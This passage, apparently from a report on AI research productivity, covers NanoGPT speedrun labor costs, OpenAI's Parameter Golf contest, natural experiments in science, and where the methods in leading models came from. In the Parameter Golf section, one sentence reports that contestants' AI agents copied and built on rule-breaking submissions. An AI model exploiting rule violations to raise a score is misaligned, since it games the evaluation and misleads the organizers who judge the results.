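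Muon set its first record in October 2024. In July 2025, the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Zhipu released Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, large open-weight models that both used it. Muon's saving at that scale is uncertain. The equal-tuning study described earlier found only a small gain from new optimizers in models with 8 billion parameters, and Kimi K2 is more than a hundred times that size. Still, Kimi K2's developers chose Muon over the standard optimizer for a very expensive training run.

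Other ideas spread to smaller projects. Karpathy wrote that many of the improvements in his nanochat model came from the speedrun (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### What the speedrun cost in hours

To compare human researchers with AI agents, METR estimated in July 2026 how much work the records had taken. It interviewed two contributors who had set about 25 records between them. For six of those records, they recalled spending 5 to 40 hours per record, 142 hours in total. The six records gave a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours of work for each 1%.

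For the other records, METR used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate hours from the code changes and the discussion around them. The model's total for the six records from the interviews was too low, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58. This gave about 1,650 hours for the whole project up to April 2026, or $250,000 at $150 an hour.

| Phase | Training time | Labor cost of each 1% speedup | Total labor cost |
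|---|---|---|---|
| Up to record 19, January 2025 | 45 to 3.1 minutes | about $200 | about $50,000 |
| Later records, to April 2026 | 3.1 to about 1.4 minutes | about $2,500 | about $200,000 |

These figures are rough. The model's estimates for the six records only weakly matched the contributors' own. For one record, a contributor remembered spending 40 hours on reading and experiments, while the model estimated about seven from a short patch. Six records are also too few to estimate the correction factor precisely, and its 95% interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62. This uncertainty alone would put the total anywhere between about 1,100 and 2,700 hours.

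The estimates also leave out a lot of time spent thinking. One of the two contributors reported about 500 hours of background work over the year, mulling over ideas and discussing them with others. METR did not assign those hours to any record, though they equal nearly a third of its total for everyone.

METR found that an invented idea took about eight times as many hours per 1% improvement as an imported one, but its instructions to the model that estimated the hours partly built in this result. METR told the model to assume that inventions require more exploration, and gave it METR's own classification of each idea. METR also told the model that later changes take longer because the code becomes more complex, yet the estimates showed no upward trend, which makes it a little more credible that effort per record stayed flat.

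Compute was a small part of the cost of the NanoGPT speedrun. The contributors METR interviewed had each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips in total, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." If the contributor with 18 records averaged 24 hours on each, that labor was worth about $65,000, so compute made up roughly 5% of the cost, while at frontier developers it is closer to two-thirds. The speedrun is therefore a favorable case for adding researchers, since each experiment takes only minutes.

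### Did ideas get harder to find?

As the NanoGPT speedrun record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, each further 1% improvement took about the same amount of labor. In the Jones equation, this means β was close to zero while efficiency doubled, though METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

A single β for the whole project would be much higher, at about 1.4. Efficiency was typically about six times as high in the later phase as in the early phase, while the cost of a 1% gain was 12.5 times as high. If λ is 1, this β implies an r of about 0.7, which is close to Stockfish's 0.83. The similarity may be a coincidence, because much of the speedrun's rise in cost came from contributors moving from borrowing ideas to inventing them.

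If the flat cost is real, the 2025 stall may have happened because fewer people were working on the project. The record did not improve for six months, but later gains were no more expensive than earlier ones. One of the two contributors METR interviewed started only in September or October 2025. The speed of a small open project might then depend heavily on whether a few people have time for it.

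### Cheap imports and prolific contributors

The low cost of early progress is a rough measure of spillovers. Cutting training time from 45 to 3.1 minutes is equivalent to about 265 successive gains of 1%. At the later price of $2,500 each, those gains would have cost more than $660,000 in labor, but the contributors spent about $50,000. This suggests that published methods and free software saved them around 4,000 hours, more than twice the hours METR counts for the entire project.

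This saving gave the project a head start, as defined in the first section. It brought the contestants to the existing frontier quickly, but once they had used the best published ideas, each further gain became 12.5 times as hard to achieve. Developers elsewhere benefited when the contestants produced something new, such as Muon.

METR also found that ten of the 38 people who had set records by April 2026 accounted for 90% of the speedup. On average, each of those ten contributed about 25 times as much as each of the other 28. Doubling the project's membership by adding people like the 28 would add only about 14% more progress. Adding a second group with the same mix of talent and commitment as the original 38 would double progress, if nobody duplicated anyone else's work.

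Newcomers to a growing field probably resemble the 28 more than the ten, because the most enthusiastic people tend to arrive early. But part of the concentration comes from timing. The two contributors METR interviewed had set 30% of the records but accounted for only 12% of the speedup, since many of the largest gains came early, when people could still import ideas. It is also hard to predict which beginners will become prolific. One of the two interviewed contributors needed about 70 hours to set a first record, mostly to learn the code and the submission process, and then set 17 more.

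### Parameter Golf

OpenAI's 2026 contest, Parameter Golf, drew a much larger crowd. Contestants had ten minutes on eight H100 chips to train a language model that, together with its code, fitted into 16 megabytes. The score was bits per byte, roughly the storage each character of unseen text would need if it were compressed using the model's predictions, so lower was better.

Parameter Golf ran from 18 March to 30 April, about six weeks, according to OpenAI's official terms. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* gives the length as eight weeks and reports that more than 1,000 people made over 2,000 submissions. The table compares the contest with the speedrun.

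| | NanoGPT speedrun | Parameter Golf |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 22 months, to March 2026 | About six weeks |
| People | 36 who set records | More than 1,000 who submitted |
| Entries | 77 records | 2,037 submissions, 48 leaderboard entries |
| Improvement | 31-fold less training time | 13.7% fewer bits per byte |
| Compute | About $3,000–4,000 for each of two prolific contributors | $1 million from a sponsor |

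The contest had far more entrants per leaderboard entry than the speedrun, but the speedrun's list omits everyone who tried but never set a record. The improvements are also measured in different units, so the table can't show which community was more productive.

Parameter Golf contestants lowered the score from 1.2244 to 1.1228 in the first five days, according to the sponsor, the computing company Runpod. The winning score was 1.0565. Those five days produced about 60% of the total gain, and the average daily gain afterwards was roughly a twelfth as large.

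*Parameter Golf* (2026), an analysis of the submissions, attributes much of the early progress to repairing a starting program that OpenAI had deliberately made weak. Better ways of splitting up text and storing the model's numbers helped a lot. Later gains came more from additions outside the network than from new network designs. These additions included blending in counts of common character sequences and letting the model keep learning from test text it had already been scored on. Most reported gains shrank when the paper compared them among competitive submissions, and only a few techniques had an independent effect.

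A large crowd thus seems to have worked through known improvements quickly, while the much smaller speedrun community took months. After that, crowding was severe, and many submissions were small changes to the leading entries. Copying quickly spread good ideas but also bad ones. When a submission broke the rules and got an unusually good score, other contestants' AI agents sometimes copied the idea and built on it.

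On some days OpenAI received hundreds of submissions, more than its staff could inspect, so it built a program based on its coding agent, Codex, to flag entries for human review. After the deadline, the organizer cocohearts (2026) described using several Codex graders in parallel to check 192 late submissions. CodeSOTA's *OpenAI Parameter Golf*, a reconstruction of the contest's history, lists 48 entries from the official leaderboard, or about one for every 42 submissions. A few organizers have to reject the rest, and their work grows with the number of participants.

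Parameter Golf's many entrants brought benefits that didn't improve the winning model but could help a field in the longer run. A separate track for unusual approaches attracted methods that few people would have tried in a short contest, and half of its leaderboard entries beat the starting program. OpenAI also used the contest to find people to hire.

### What AI agents added

AI agents have contributed to both contests, mostly by refining human ideas. Four of the speedrun's 77 records credit an AI system along with a person. *Aster* (2026) puts the gains from three of them at 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%, which METR's analyst found similar to typical human records of the time. Recursive's later gain was 2.8%. In a separate track that counts training steps instead of time, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes agents that beat the human record of 2,990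 steps by reaching 2,930 after about 10,000 runs. The agents relied on ideas people had recently posted, and they failed to improve on the baseline when the researchers allowed only new ideas. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger experiment without internet access, in which the best of 18 models closed 82% of the gap between the starting program and the human record, again without a fundamentally new method.

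METR's July study compares agents with people by cost, using an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a human researcher would achieve the same gain. Below that budget, the agent is the better value. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each for chips and model use, starting from the speedrun's 78th record. Two older models showed no real progress when METR re-tested their results. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which gives horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. But these horizons depend on a shaky estimate of human costs. If a 1% gain cost people $1,000, the horizons would fall to $120 and $160, and if it cost them $10,000, they would rise to $14,400 and $9,400. In Parameter Golf, the vast majority of submitters mentioned using agents, so the number of contestants is a poor guide to how many hours people worked.

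### Limits of the records

All of these projects are small compared with the work at leading companies. The speedrun's model has 124 million parameters, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more, and some gains change with scale. Jordan acknowledges that certain tricks, such as limiting how confident the model's predictions can be, probably won't work in large models. In October 2024, when the speedrun was about 3.5 times as fast as at the start, he used its program to train a model 12 times as large. That model matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of commonsense reasoning and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. Most of the gain remained at the larger size, though the model was still far smaller than frontier models.

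Each project also has a single numerical goal that takes minutes to check. Much of AI research has no such goal, including deciding which data to collect or which abilities to train, and testing whether a method works may require a very expensive run. Volunteer communities may do especially well at problems that are cheap to score reliably, so their productivity here probably overstates what they could add elsewhere.

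The speedrun's records leave out most failures. Both interviewed contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and METR could interview only people who had succeeded. Someone who spent a month on the contest without setting a record does not appear in the log. Including these people would raise the estimated effort per gain and lower the average output per person, perhaps by a lot. Stockfish's count of tests avoids this problem, which is a good reason to trust its r more than any figure from the speedrun.

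Work outside the projects is harder to account for. Three of the six records in METR's interviews drew on published papers, and the total leaves out the hours spent on those papers. The research literature was also growing quickly throughout the speedrun. The effort needed for each gain held steady after January 2025, which could mean that new ideas weren't getting harder to find. It could also mean that they were, but that a growing number of outside researchers gave contestants enough new material to make up for it.

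## Natural experiments from other sciences

The speedrun's contestants kept drawing on new outside research, so we can't tell how they would have done without it. In other sciences, outside events have sometimes cut researchers off from their colleagues' work or brought many new researchers into a field at once. Economists call such events natural experiments, and they compare the affected fields with similar fields that were not affected. If the event was unrelated to how promising the fields were, this comparison avoids the reverse causation that distorts trends in AI, where good results attract people.

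### German Jewish chemists in the United States

In April 1933, the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university staff. It extended the order to Austria after annexing it in 1938. The dismissals removed 93 of the two countries' 535 chemistry professors and lecturers from their posts, and 26 of those dismissed later worked in the United States.

Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, studied 166 classes of American patents in which German or Austrian academic chemists had patented between 1920 and 1970. They compared the number of patents by US inventors, excluding the émigrés' own, in the 60 classes where émigrés held patents and the 106 where they did not.

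| Yearly patents by US inventors, per class | Before 1933 | From 1933 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 classes with émigré patents | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| 106 classes without | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |

The simplest estimate of the émigrés' effect is the difference between the two changes, about 108 patents per class each year. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if the émigrés had never come. Adjusting for the age of each class, foreign patenting and agreements among firms to pool patents lowers the estimate to 75 patents, or 31% of the comparison group's average.

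The émigrés may have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, since their patent classes were about four years younger on average. To account for this, Moser's team predicted the émigrés' fields from the classes in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, whether or not those chemists later reached the United States. The chemists had picked their topics without knowing what would flourish in America years later. With this method, the estimated increase is 71%.

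Most of the increase came from newcomers. About 58 more US inventors a year entered each émigré class than expected from the comparison classes, and three-quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Inventors already active in the émigrés' fields became slightly less likely to patent.

The effect seems too large for 26 professors to have caused alone. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes comes to about 4,500 a year, although a patent listed in two classes counts twice. Moser's team suggests that the professors were part of a larger movement and identifies 34 younger German chemists who also moved to the United States. These classes may also have grown partly for other reasons. The increase was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, two decades after the first dismissals. Allowing each class to continue its own pre-1933 trend left the yearly estimates about the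 same size, but many were no longer clearly different from zero.

The newcomers may also have left other work. An engineer who moves from electrical to chemical patents adds to the number of chemical patents but not necessarily to the country's total.

### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

Soviet mathematicians worked in near isolation until about 1990. The authorities opened their foreign mail and required special permission to publish abroad. Soviet mathematicians also specialized differently from Americans. In the late 1980s, they wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, 1,051 of its roughly 12,000 active mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States.

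Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, ranked 29,392 American mathematicians by how closely the mix of subjects in their earlier work matched the Soviet mix. They estimated that after 1992, an American with exactly the Soviet mix published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one with an unrelated mix. Over 17 years, the difference adds up to 2.2 papers, about a third of the average American mathematician's output.

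Few people came close to an exact match. Among Americans who supervised doctoral students, the average correlation with the Soviet mix was 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match. A mathematician with that correlation would have lost about 3% of the average output, compared with a third for a perfect match.

Borjas and Doran also used each American's career up to 1991 to forecast the papers they would write in 1992–1999.

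| Group | Forecast papers a year | Actual papers a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Americans closest to the Soviet mix | 5,062 | 4,015 | −21% |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 | +2% |
| Quarter furthest from it | 901 | 1,253 | +39% |
| Soviet émigrés | | 371 | |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 | −2% |

The Americans together published about 600 fewer papers a year than forecast, and the émigrés' papers offset more than half of that shortfall. The remaining 2% gap is within the margin of error. The forecast was also off by 39% for the group that the émigrés should have affected least, so it is an unreliable guide to what would have happened without them.

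In a second calculation, covering 1992–2008, the total was 4% above the forecast of what it would have been without the influx. The standard error implies a range from about −1% to +8%. The émigrés' own papers equaled about 6% of the forecast, so the data are compatible with the émigrés adding all of that output to the total or none of it.

Crowding out was plausible because the number of jobs barely changed. American mathematics departments that grant PhDs had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help bring in Soviet mathematicians, and all refused. In 1991, 12% of new American PhDs in mathematics were unemployed. Early-career mathematicians who worked on Soviet-style subjects became much more likely to stop publishing.

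The number of papers is a poor measure of discovery when journals print a fixed number of pages, because an influx of good ideas can't raise it much. Harvard's Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* in 1990 that a Soviet visitor had given him access to work relevant to a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Help like that may never appear in a count of papers. Citations might capture some of it. Total citations were also about 4% above the forecast, but this difference was within the margin of error too.

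### Why the two influxes had different results

Both studies found that established researchers gained nothing on average from their country's influx of newcomers. Borjas and Doran found that even Americans who wrote papers with an émigré produced no more highly cited work than before, but they avoided the losses that others in the same subjects suffered.

The disagreement is about totals that cover different people. Borjas and Doran's total covers only the émigrés and Americans who had already published by 1989. Moser and colleagues count everyone, including the newcomers who account for the gain. Including younger researchers might improve the mathematics total, but the evidence on them is discouraging. Students with an émigré supervisor later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year, but only about 3% of students had one. Students whose American supervisors worked on Soviet-style subjects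 published less, and the net effect on the average student was slightly negative.

The more important difference was whether a field could expand. A chemical company could hire more people to pursue profitable research, and the patent office did not limit the number of patents. A mathematics department with a fixed number of posts could hire an émigré only by turning someone else away. Time also matters, since jobs in American universities were scarce in the 1930s too, and most of the growth in chemical patents came after the Second World War.

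Studies of researchers who left or died suggest that researchers help one another mainly through training and collaboration. According to Borjas and Doran's summary, Waldinger found that doctoral students in Germany did worse after the Nazis dismissed their supervisors, but the dismissed scientists' colleagues kept up their output. Azoulay and colleagues found that the coauthors of star scientists became much less productive after the star died. If the same is true in AI, universities may matter more for the people they train than for the papers they publish.

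### Losing access to other people's research

Open publication helps researchers who never meet the author, and the best evidence on its value comes from times when it stopped. The First World War split scientists into Allied and German-led camps. Journals arrived late or not at all, organizers cancelled international conferences, and Allied scientists boycotted German and Austrian colleagues for years after the war.

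Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. They compared scientists in the same country whose fields had relied on research from different places. American biochemists, for example, had relied heavily on the best research from countries on the enemy side in World War I, while American biologists had relied on American work. After 1914, the biochemists' yearly output of papers fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists in fields that had relied on enemy research also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

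The effect depended mostly on the very best research. Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3%. Above-median scientists lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as those below the median, partly because productive scientists have more papers to lose.

War disrupts research in many other ways, so Iaria's team repeated the comparison within each field and camp and left out chemists, the scientists most involved in weapons work. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries to see whether the scientists who depended on foreign work had died in greater numbers. The result held. Scientists also kept citing enemy research from before the war, which suggests they stopped citing newer work because they hadn't seen it. But the war stopped journals, visits and conferences at the same time, so the study can't separate their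 effects.

Much milder restrictions have also had an effect. Around 2000, a public project and a company named Celera were both sequencing the human genome. The public project released its data within a day. Celera published its draft in 2001 and let academics use the data for free in non-commercial research, but companies had to pay for the data and negotiate a license before selling anything based on it. The restriction on each gene ended once the public project had sequenced it too, by 2003 at the latest.

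Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, compared the 1,682 human genes that Celera had held with others from a total of 27,882. By 2009, a Celera gene had an average of 1.2 papers linking it to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

Celera's genes may have been less interesting because the public project had already sequenced the most promising ones. Williams tested this by following the same genes before and after the restriction ended, and by comparing Celera genes that became public sooner with those that became public later. Among Celera's genes, measures of a gene's expected value did not predict when the public project reached it. Williams estimated that the restriction reduced later research and products by 20% to 30%.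 The restriction lasted two years at most, but research stayed lower for much longer.

Williams also describes a study by Murray and colleagues (2008) of genetically engineered mice whose use DuPont had restricted. After the restrictions ended, citations to papers about those mice rose by 20% to 40% relative to citations to papers about similar, unrestricted mice. The restrictions had also narrowed the range of experiments researchers tried. Citations are a weaker measure than Williams's diagnostic tests, since a paper can gain citations without leading to anything new.

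Sharing the materials themselves seems to have a similar effect. Biological resource centers store living cells and microbes and send samples to laboratories on request. According to Iaria and colleagues, Furman and Stern (2011) found that researchers were more likely to build on materials after a center acquired them. Scientists tend to deposit their most useful materials, so Furman and Stern relied on cases where outside events had moved collections from one institution to another.

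All of these access studies show that restrictions move researchers away from a topic, but they overstate the loss to science if those researchers do equally useful work elsewhere. A biologist who avoids a restricted gene may study an unrestricted one instead, which would widen the measured gap between the two kinds of gene even if the total amount of research stayed the same.

### Races to publish first

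Competition from Celera may also have sped up the public genome project, which had planned to finish in 2005. Within months of Celera's founding in May 1998, the project's leaders moved the date to 2003, and many observers credit Celera for the change. Celera's restrictions reduced later work on some genes, but its entry may have brought the whole sequence forward by as much as two years, so Williams does not conclude that Celera harmed genetics overall.

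Competition can also lower quality. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein's *Race to the Bottom* studies structural biology, where teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive that includes objective measures of each structure's quality. Hill and Stein predicted each project's importance from what was known before it started. The more promising projects attracted more competing teams, and those teams finished faster but produced lower-quality structures.

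No outside event assigned the teams to projects, so this isn't a natural experiment in the strict sense. Important proteins may also be harder to study, which would lower quality even without a race. However, the drop in quality was smaller among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, so the race probably caused some of it. Some of the time saved by competition is therefore lost when later researchers have to redo the work.

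### Which results apply to machine learning

The lessons about access apply best to AI because machine learning depends heavily on shared methods and code. Copying a repository takes seconds and is far easier than shipping a lab mouse, so any barrier to sharing in AI is mostly the developer's choice. Developers now keep the training code of most notable models private.

The loss could be smaller than in genetics, because a paper or a released model often gives outsiders enough clues to rebuild a method. It could also be larger, because rebuilding a method that works only at large scale takes compute that outsiders don't have. Iaria's result suggests that the second case deserves more concern, because the rest of the literature doesn't replace the best work when only that work disappears from view.

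The Jones equation can convert such a loss into a delay. Suppose that secrecy permanently cut the pace of discovery across all of AI by 20% to 30% at any given level of technology and effort. With the chess parameters, progress would at first slow from threefold a year to between 2.2-fold and 2.4-fold. The pace would then recover, leaving the field five to eight months behind where it would otherwise have been. This estimate is probably too high, because it ignores researchers who move to open topics and because much AI research would remain open.

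The evidence on adding people is harder to apply to AI. Conferences have expanded with submissions and companies have hired quickly, so newcomers could join without pushing others out. In that respect, AI since 2012 looks more like American chemistry than American mathematics. Adoption is also much faster in AI. Muon went from a speedrun record to large commercial models in nine months, so the benefits of an influx should not take two decades to appear.

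Compute may now limit AI research as faculty posts limited mathematics. If a university admits more doctoral students without buying more chips, the extra papers may mostly displace other papers. A company whose chips are growing as fast as its staff avoids this problem. The same growth in researchers could therefore raise the rate of discovery in one part of the field and mainly cause crowding in another. New limits on submissions per author suggest that reviewers' time is becoming scarce too.

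The influxes also differ greatly in size. The 336 Soviet émigrés equaled about 1% of the number of Americans in Borjas and Doran's sample, while the number of computer science authors on arXiv doubled in four years. Neither study offers much guidance on growth that large, which brings in less experienced people as well as established experts.

### Could AI have its own natural experiment?

No study of this design appears to have measured how an AI release changed the rate of algorithmic progress. The main obstacle is the lack of a comparison group. When Google released TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks, in 2015, researchers in every subfield could download it at once. Developers may also choose to release something at a given time because interest is already growing, which brings back the problem of reverse causation.

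The speedrun offers a small before-and-after test because its hardware and target stayed the same when contestants switched to FlexAttention. The switch lowered the record time, but nobody knows whether the software also made later improvements easier to find, because no comparison group worked without it.

The release of an open-weight model could provide a better test if the model were useful for some research topics and useless for others. A study could compare progress on the two sets of topics before and after the release. It would have to re-run methods from both periods at equal compute. Even then, the benefit would look larger than it was if researchers moved to the topics where the model helped.

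The American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022, come closer to an outside shock. They reduced China's access to compute while leaving its researchers in place, so they could help show how well researchers can substitute for chips. But Chinese companies had stockpiled chips, and Nvidia designed versions that met the early rules, so the shortage had no clear starting date. Researchers short of chips also have a stronger reason to look for efficient methods. Faster algorithmic progress in China after 2022 could therefore mean that compute matters less than expected, or that scarcity changed what researchers chose to work on.

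## Where the methods in leading AI models came from

Without a natural experiment, researchers can still trace a finished model's methods back to whoever published them first, but only if the developer explains how it built the model. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) did this for two models with detailed technical reports. They were Meta's Llama 3, from July 2024, and DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, which its Chinese developer used a month later as the base for the reasoning model R1. Barnett lists 36 pretraining methods, with the date of each one's first paper, the inventors' sector and country, and, where the papers allow it, the compute used in their experiments.

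### Eleven methods and their inventors

The table shows nine of Barnett's methods, plus DPO and GRPO from post-training, which his list leaves out. The last column names a 2025 model whose technical report also describes the method. OpenAI's gpt-oss is an open-weight model, and Olmo 3 comes from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI.

| Method | What it does | First paper | Inventors | Time until Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 | Also in |
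|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into common word fragments | August 2015 | University of Edinburgh | 8.9 years | gpt-oss |
| Transformer | Sets the basic design of the network | June 2017 | Google | 7.1 years | gpt-oss |
| RMSNorm | Keeps signals in a steady range at low cost | October 2019 | University of Edinburgh | 4.8 years | gpt-oss |
| Rotary position embedding | Encodes word order | February 2021 | Zhuiyi, a Chinese company | 3.5 years | gpt-oss |
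| FlashAttention | Speeds up the transformer's main step by moving less data in memory | May 2022 | Stanford University | 2.2 years | gpt-oss |
| Grouped-query attention | Cuts the memory a model needs when it writes | May 2023 | Google | 14 months | gpt-oss |
| DPO | Trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers | May 2023 | Stanford University | 14 months | Olmo 3 |
| DeepSeekMoE | Runs only a few small parts of the network for each word | January 2024 | DeepSeek | 11 months | Kimi K2 |
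| GRPO | Rewards an answer for beating the model's other answers to the same question | February 2024 | DeepSeek | 11 months | Olmo 3 |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains a model to predict several words ahead | April 2024 | Meta | 8 months | GLM-4.5 |
| Multi-head latent attention | Compresses the model's memory of earlier text | May 2024 | DeepSeek | 8 months | Kimi K2 |

Universities produced four of these eleven methods, but only seven of Barnett's 36, or 19%. Companies produced the other 29, and their papers often helped competitors. DeepSeek-V3 uses 17 of the listed methods. DeepSeek developed five of them, universities developed three, and other companies developed nine, including multi-token prediction, which came from Meta.

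The adoption times are upper limits, because earlier models had often already used a method. OpenAI's first GPT model used the transformer within a year, and Llama 2 used grouped-query attention after two months. Volunteers sometimes adopted a method before companies did. EleutherAI, an online research group, used rotary embeddings in GPT-J four months after they appeared, and Google used them in PaLM the next year. The shorter times at the bottom of the table don't show that adoption has sped up, because a method from 2024 could appear in these two models only if their developers adopted it within months.

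Barnett also credits each method to a single paper, which leaves out the earlier research behind it. Google's transformer relies on attention, which a group at the University of Montreal introduced for translation in 2014. DeepSeekMoE is a version of mixture of experts, an idea that researchers at MIT and the University of Toronto published in 1991. Counting this earlier research would raise the universities' share, but there is no obvious rule for how far back to go.

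The sample is also biased because companies choose what to disclose. Closed models are missing entirely, and Barnett warns that developers cite their own work more readily than other people's. The sector labels are coarse. For example, LLM.int8(), a way to store a model's numbers in less memory, counts as an industry method, though its lead author was a doctoral student at the University of Washington. A simple count also treats all methods as equally important, but Gundlach and colleagues credit most of the efficiency gain to just two, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, which came from Google and its sister company DeepMind.

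### The gap in compute

Methods from universities took far less compute to develop than methods from companies. Among the 27 methods whose experiments used more than a negligible amount, the median was about 4 × 10^20 operations for universities and 1 × 10^22 for companies, a 27-fold difference. Four H100 chips running at their full rated speed would need about a day for the first amount and a month for the second. The same chips would need 15 months to repeat DeepSeek's experiments on multi-head latent attention.

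*$100K or 100 Days* (2024) asked university researchers how many GPUs (the graphics processors that run most AI work) they could use and for how long. A typical respondent could use about four at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that accepted papers on foundation models, the large models that people adapt to many tasks, also used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few projects used very many.

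Academics have uneven access to larger machines. According to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report from a US National Science Foundation workshop, shared campus clusters usually have a few hundred suitable GPUs, and researchers often wait a long time to use them. Some academics use company clusters with up to tens of thousands of GPUs through internships and joint projects. The US also offers researchers time on national machines, but the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of users and three-quarters of the computing time between 2014 and 2023.

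*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) found that as the gap in compute between companies and universities opened, purely academic teams became less common in compute-heavy topics, especially foundation models. This is a correlation, and part of it could be due to companies' higher salaries drawing people who wanted to build large models away from universities.

Barnett's data suggest that limited compute rules out some kinds of discovery but not others. About half of the 36 methods could have been developed with no more than eight H100s, or with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2. Most universities can't develop methods for spreading training across many chips, even when those methods involve little calculation. Nvidia's researchers tested one such method on hardware equal to about 480 H100s. The compute used to develop new methods has also grown 2.5-fold a year. If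 that continues, the median in 2028 will be around 10^24 operations, which would take four H100s almost eight years.

These figures cover only the successful experiments that researchers reported, so the real amounts were larger. But researchers with fewer chips would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier, so the same discoveries might have taken less computing power.

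Companies also differ greatly in how much they spend on compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

### Who does the research now

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The share of new AI PhDs who took industry jobs rose from 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020.

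Industry still builds nearly all notable models, but its share of new AI PhDs has fallen. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) finds that 62.75% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry in 2024 and 31.59% to academia. It describes industry's share as flat since 2022, while Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* (2026) gives a peak of 77% in 2022. The two can be reconciled if the number of PhDs going to industry stayed flat while the share fell. The total number of new PhDs rose 22%, so for every 100 graduates in 2022 there were 122 in 2024, and 62.75% of 122 is about 77. In that case, universities absorbed the growth.

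If universities contribute to progress mainly by training people, the extra PhDs who stay may add more than their papers do, provided they have enough chips.

Highly cited papers are a less reliable guide to where methods came from. Stanford HAI credits companies with six of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, but Google alone appears on seven, so the company total evidently leaves out papers that companies wrote with universities. Such joint papers are common, and *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that their number and share at leading conferences have grown since 2017–18. In that paper's data, Microsoft's laboratory in Asia appears on 612 papers, Alibaba on 544 and Google on only 57.

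Companies' papers seem to have more influence than university papers. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) summarizes an earlier analysis in which papers from industry teams were more likely to be highly cited and disruptive, and proposed more state-of-the-art models. This may be partly because companies publish only their strongest results, and partly because a well-known company's paper gets attention regardless of its quality.

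### Secrecy and what it does to the measurements

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most compute-intensive models. About half of notable models had open-source training code in 2020, compared with four of 95 in 2025. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some papers on generative AI for six months.

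Companies have also retreated from conferences. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the share of papers funded by industry rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020, and has since fallen by about a seventh. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in papers with company authors at five conferences. The remaining company papers document their experiments better than before, and the study suggests that they may be essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds. If so, the work that companies consider valuable no longer appears at these conferences.

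Secrecy distorts any measurement that relies on public papers. Suppose companies find ten lasting improvements every year and universities find four. If companies publish eight of theirs, universities will account for a third of the published discoveries. If companies later publish only two, the universities' share will rise to two-thirds and the field will seem to discover half as much, although only what companies publish has changed. A university may also get credit for an idea that a company had already used in secret for a year.

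Secrecy also affects estimates of r. Company researchers who stop publishing drop out of author counts, so measured effort grows more slowly than actual effort. If progress is measured by the efficiency of finished models, it still includes the secret improvements, so dividing it by measured effort overstates r.

Frontier developers still use some open work. Six of the eleven methods in the table appear in OpenAI's gpt-oss, and three of those six came from universities. However, OpenAI may have built gpt-oss from public methods to avoid revealing what it uses in its best models. The evidence that its best models use open work is indirect. Frontier developers' engineers read the same papers as everyone else and can try a published method with little effort.

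### How far open weights trail

Open-weight models are another indication of what the open community can do. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capability index. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points.

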